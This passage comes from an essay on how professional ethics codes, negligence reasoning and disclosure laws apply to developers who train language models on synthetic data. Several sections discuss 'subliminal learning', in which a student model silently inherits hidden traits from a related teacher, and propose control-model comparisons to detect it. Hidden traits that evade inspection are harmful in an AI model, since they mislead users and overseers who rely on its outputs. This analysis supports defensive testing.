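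The American Statistical Association goes furthest, requiring practitioners to understand where data came from before using them and to communicate how the data were generated. For synthetic text, that would presumably include the model and the prompts. It seems reasonable to expect developers to find out what they can and be open about what they don't know, since a stricter reading would rule out training on the open web, where nobody knows who or what wrote every page. The association also says leaders should encourage checks of a model's performance over time and across relevant groups of people. A test of this kind revealed the growing gender gap in the experiment with biographies.

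The codes also differ on carelessness, which BCS addresses more directly. IEEE tells members not to injure others by "false or malicious actions", which does not describe a developer who accidentally passes on a hidden trait. Other IEEE duties could apply, such as disclosing dangers promptly. BCS has a similar rule that also covers negligence and inaction, so a member who never ran an obvious test could be in breach. BCS also expects the leader of a "first of kind project" to use peer review where appropriate.

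Opinion researchers have been quicker to mention synthetic data by name. The June 2026 version of *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), covers "synthetic responses", meaning answers that an AI system generates in place of a person. Researchers must label these answers, explain how they generated them and report how many human responses they collected. They should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey". In a summary of the changes, AAPOR (2026) also announced that it would replace its fixed five-year review cycle with more frequent reviews because AI is changing so quickly. Market researchers made a similar change in 2025, according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*.

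These rules cover data that researchers report to the public, not model training. They could still help a developer who later trains on the data, since the developer could use the same labels as readers to identify which answers came from a machine.

The Association for Institutional Research (AIR), whose members analyse data for colleges and universities, decided not to name generative AI in its principles. Its board discussed the question in January 2026 and concluded that the principles already covered the technology. AIR (2026) praised their "evergreen nature". General principles last longer than technical rules, and ACM's code, for example, still applies to a technology that barely existed in 2018. But a developer can agree with everything a code says about integrity and still not realise that a list of numbers needs checking. The American Statistical Association could be more specific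 in the next version of its code, which its ethics committee planned to work on during 2026, according to the association's *Global Ethics Day* (2025).

### Three situations

ACM describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions and "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". People may therefore disagree about what it requires in a particular case. The table gives one reasonable interpretation for three common uses of model-written text:

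| | Scraping unlabelled model text | Distilling from a teacher with an undetected trait | Reusing outputs that carry a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Estimate how much of the text is synthetic, and keep older human text for comparison | Check how closely the teacher and student are related, and test the teacher | Compare the outputs with those of older models, and check what the training reward favours |
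| At release | Test rare subjects, and disclose that some of the data may be synthetic | Name the teacher, compare the student with a control, and plan further tests | Disclose any habit that affects users, and compare the model with several earlier versions |
| After harm appears | Correct the model and warn the people affected | Retrain from an unaffected model, and warn anyone who reused the data | Remove the cause, and clean the stored outputs |

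Perhaps a third of new web pages contain AI-written text, so a developer who scrapes the web should expect to find some in the data. Detectors miss too much of it for the developer to remove it all, so being honest about what remains is an important part of the developer's duty. Principle 1.3 of the ACM Code of Ethics requires full disclosure of a system's limitations and potential problems to the appropriate people. Principle 2.8 adds that public access to a system does not by itself imply permission to use it, which matters for scraping whether a person or a model wrote the page.

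ACM also asks professionals to give more attention to the needs of less advantaged groups when interests conflict. A developer who can do only a few careful checks might therefore start with small languages, which are more exposed to bad synthetic text.

Companies whose models generate the pages also have duties. A company with a billion users arguably runs part of society's infrastructure, so principle 3.7 would require it to monitor where its output ends up. It could also watermark its output. Scrapers are easier to blame because they choose their training data, but watermarks would help them identify synthetic text much more reliably.

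Before researchers described subliminal learning in July 2025, a careful developer distilling a model could reasonably have stopped after filtering the teacher's answers and finding nothing wrong. That check is no longer enough when the teacher and student are closely related. Training a control student for comparison is cheap for a small model and 10,000 lists of numbers, but it could nearly double the cost of a large distillation run.

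Developers will also struggle to know when to stop testing, because no comparison can rule out every hidden trait. Principle 2.5 then requires them either to reassess the model frequently or not to release it. One objection is that nobody can reliably predict all the risks of any large language model, so the rule applies to every one of them and gives little guidance about this one.

In a later statement on algorithmic systems, ACM (2022) argued that the risks of using such systems should be proportional to the problems they address. A model that suggests names for pets might need only a short test, while one that drafts X-ray reports would need regular checks for as long as a hospital uses it. The developer must still judge what is proportional, but the principle gives a reason to spend more on testing some models than others.

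If harm appears, filtering the data again will not help, so the developer would probably have to retrain from an earlier model. If the teacher's answers are in a public dataset, other people's models may have the trait too. The American Statistical Association is clearer than ACM about this, since it asks practitioners to pass corrections on to others who rely on their results.

OpenAI met several of these duties in its response to the goblins by removing the cause, cleaning the training data and publishing what it had learned. Its instruction to Codex was a weaker remedy because it only mitigated the problem.

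OpenAI could perhaps have acted sooner, when it first measured the rise in November 2025. Principle 2.5 suggests that an unexplained change is worth investigating even if the words themselves are harmless. However, this is easier to see in hindsight, and a company cannot investigate every odd word. It would be more practical to investigate when a word's use grows over several versions.

### Responsibility for effects that nobody foresaw

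There is a simple argument that nobody is to blame in cases like these. People deserve blame for an effect only if they could reasonably have foreseen it. Early in 2025, nobody could reasonably have foreseen that training on lists of numbers would make a model name owls as its favourite animal, so nobody deserved blame if it happened.

The argument is convincing for that early period, but it stops applying once researchers publish an effect, because other developers can then foresee that kind of effect even if they can't foresee the particular case. A builder who digs in a city street may not know where the gas pipe is, but knows that streets have gas pipes and that somebody should check. Developers who distil closely related models are now in the same position with hidden traits.

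A defender of the argument could answer that this makes foresight too easy. Anyone can foresee that something may go wrong, and it would be unfair to blame developers for every surprise on that basis. A useful standard is whether a developer can work out what to check from the published description. A warning that training may have unexpected effects is too general to meet this standard, but a warning that a student may pick up hidden traits from a closely related teacher is specific enough. A developer could respond to it by comparing that student with a student of a neutral teacher.

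Developers can also be at fault for not knowing about a risk. BCS requires members to keep up with developments in their field, and ACM says professional competence includes continued learning. Professionals can't use ignorance as a defence if they have read nothing about model collapse since 2023, or if they never ran an easy and obvious test, such as asking a chatbot who made it.

American law has a well-known way to think about how much care is reasonable. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that it is negligent to skip a precaution if

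*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that testing a medical model on rare findings costs $20,000, and that a missed fault would cause $5 million of harm. If the chance of such a fault is 1%, the expected loss is $50,000 and the developer should run the test. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $5,000 and skipping the test would not be negligent by this formula.

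The formula is hard to apply to an effect that nobody has studied, because nobody knows *P*. Each published experiment gives developers a better reason to think that *P* is not close to zero, so research can turn an optional precaution into an expected one. The formula, which none of the five codes uses, also ignores who bears the loss. A patient might reasonably object to a calculation that treats an injury the same way as damage to a barge.

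Finally, people can have a duty to help repair harm even if they are not to blame for causing it. Someone who is pushed and spills coffee on a stranger's laptop may not be at fault, but should still help clean it up. Principle 1.2 seems to reflect this, since it requires people to mitigate harm they did not intend. An early developer who passed on a hidden trait might therefore deserve no blame for the training, but serious blame for leaving the model in use after discovering the problem.

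*Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts: The Rules* (2011) is more cautious, holding people responsible only for the effects of a computing product that they could reasonably have foreseen, including effects after its release. Keith Miller and other scholars wrote this short statement to apply to anyone who designs, develops, deploys or knowingly uses such a product. Miller later helped to lead the task force for the ACM Code, whose duty to repair harm is not limited to what people could have foreseen.

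### The problem of many hands

Even when a harm is foreseeable, it may be unclear who is to blame. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a system, each may have done only a small part and known little about the rest, so no one may meet the usual conditions for blame. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, poor safety design and an inadequate response to early reports all contributed.

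Nissenbaum identified three other obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while denying liability for it. The first two have close equivalents today. Developers can dismiss an error as an ordinary hallucination, or say that "the model" picked up a strange habit, although people chose its training data and reward.

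Synthetic data involve more people and organizations in a model's development and make their roles harder to trace. One company may train a teacher model, a researcher may publish the teacher's answers, a start-up may fine-tune a student model on them, and a hospital may buy the student. The start-up may not know that the teacher had a hidden trait. As in the network of five connected models, checking its own data might not reveal the problem.

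According to *The Rules*, responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves, so adding a fourth company to the chain does not reduce the responsibility of the other three. If the teacher model's developer and the start-up could each have found the trait with a reasonable test, each is responsible for not running it.

This could be harsh on small developers at the end of a long chain, who have the least information and often the least money. Limiting responsibility to what each person could reasonably foresee helps them, since a start-up cannot test for a fault in a model it does not know about. But this limit also means that withholding information can reduce other people's responsibility without making the harm less likely. The practical remedy is for each developer to pass on a record of which models generated the data and which tests the developer ran. A hospital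 that received this record would know what to check and could fairly be expected to check it.

Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) propose another remedy in the first checklist of *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*: a team should write down which of its members is responsible for using the playbook to improve the technology's ethical impact. This is a simple way to stop everyone assuming that somebody else is doing it, at least within one organisation. They also recognise "unpredictable but real downstream harms", but define them as the result of using a system in unexpected ways or settings. That definition doesn't cover harm from a model's hidden trait, which could occur even when people use the model exactly as its developer intended.

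### How much force the codes have

A professional body can enforce its code only against its members. ACM had nearly 100,000 members in 2018 (Help Net Security, *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*), a small fraction of the world's programmers. Its code has influence beyond those members because other organizations have drawn on it. AAAI, an association for AI researchers, adapted it for AI professionals, and IITPSA (2021), South Africa's institute for IT professionals, uses many of the same principles.

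ACM's ethics committee judges complaints against members, and a violation can lead to "remedial action". BCS requires members to report any breach they know of and can expel an offender. Programmers can usually work without a membership or licence, though, whereas expulsion from a medical register can end a doctor's career. BCS states that its code governs individuals, not the ethics of their employers. The American Statistical Association's ethical guidelines include an appendix for organisations, but an association of individuals has little power over the companies that usually make the decisions about training data.

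A code could still work by changing people's decisions. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that posed ethical problems, and told some of them to consider the ACM Code. They found no observable difference between these participants' answers and the control group's.

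The result is discouraging, but the experiment tested only the effect of briefly reading the code before making some hypothetical choices. With 168 participants, the researchers could also have missed a small effect. A code might have more influence when it is taught over years, or when an engineer can cite it in an argument with a manager, but the experiment tested neither. The result does suggest that a company should not expect much from just sending its staff a link to the code.

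Kapania and colleagues interviewed 29 people from 14 American organisations between May and August 2024. Nineteen were building generative AI, and ten specialised in its responsible use. Developers most often checked synthetic data by "eyeballing" some examples, and some acknowledged that different people inspected the data in different ways.

Spot-checking often misses rare faults. If one synthetic example in 1,000 has a serious error, someone who reads 100 random examples has only about a 10% chance of finding one. They would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Reading more examples would not help detect a trait that is invisible in the text.

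One interviewee's team was testing how a model handled different cultural identities and found that "all the responses were about tacos". A single example that mentioned Mexican food had got into the prompts and overridden other instructions. Manual inspection caught the error because it was frequent and ridiculous, like the goblins. Another team treated outputs as high quality if the model that generated them was more than 90% confident in them, and the interviewee recognised that this was circular. The same kind of check had failed in the experiments on eigenvalues and computer code.

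The interviewees knew about many of these problems. Some expected a mixture of good synthetic data and real data to prevent serious decline from model collapse, while others feared that errors would build up. But they were short of time. One developer said of checking the data that "people just don't want to do [it] right now" because everything was urgent. Another described several failed attempts to document synthetic data better, which did not fit the team's pace.

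Some developers knew that their checks were inadequate and went ahead, which makes it harder to excuse later harm as unforeseeable. But they may not deserve all the blame, since an engineer who asks for another month of testing may lose the argument. ACM expects leaders to support policies that reflect its code, and the IEEE Computer Society tells managers not to punish anyone for raising ethical concerns. These duties for leaders and managers may matter more in practice than another rule for engineers.

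The interviews are limited evidence about the industry. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, all the developers were in the United States, and the interviews took place before anyone had published on subliminal learning. All the researchers had worked for a large technology company, which gave them access to the industry but may have influenced how they saw its risks. They did not try to measure how common each practice was.

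Laws can require disclosure from companies that no professional body can discipline. The European Union's AI Act requires a summary of training data. According to Kapania and colleagues, a 2024 draft of the accompanying code of practice also recommended that developers record how they generated synthetic data and which models they used. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to state publicly whether they used synthetic data generation in development. Neither disclosure rule requires developers to test how synthetic data affects their models. A company could truthfully report that it had distilled one of its own models without it or its customers knowing what else the student model had learned.
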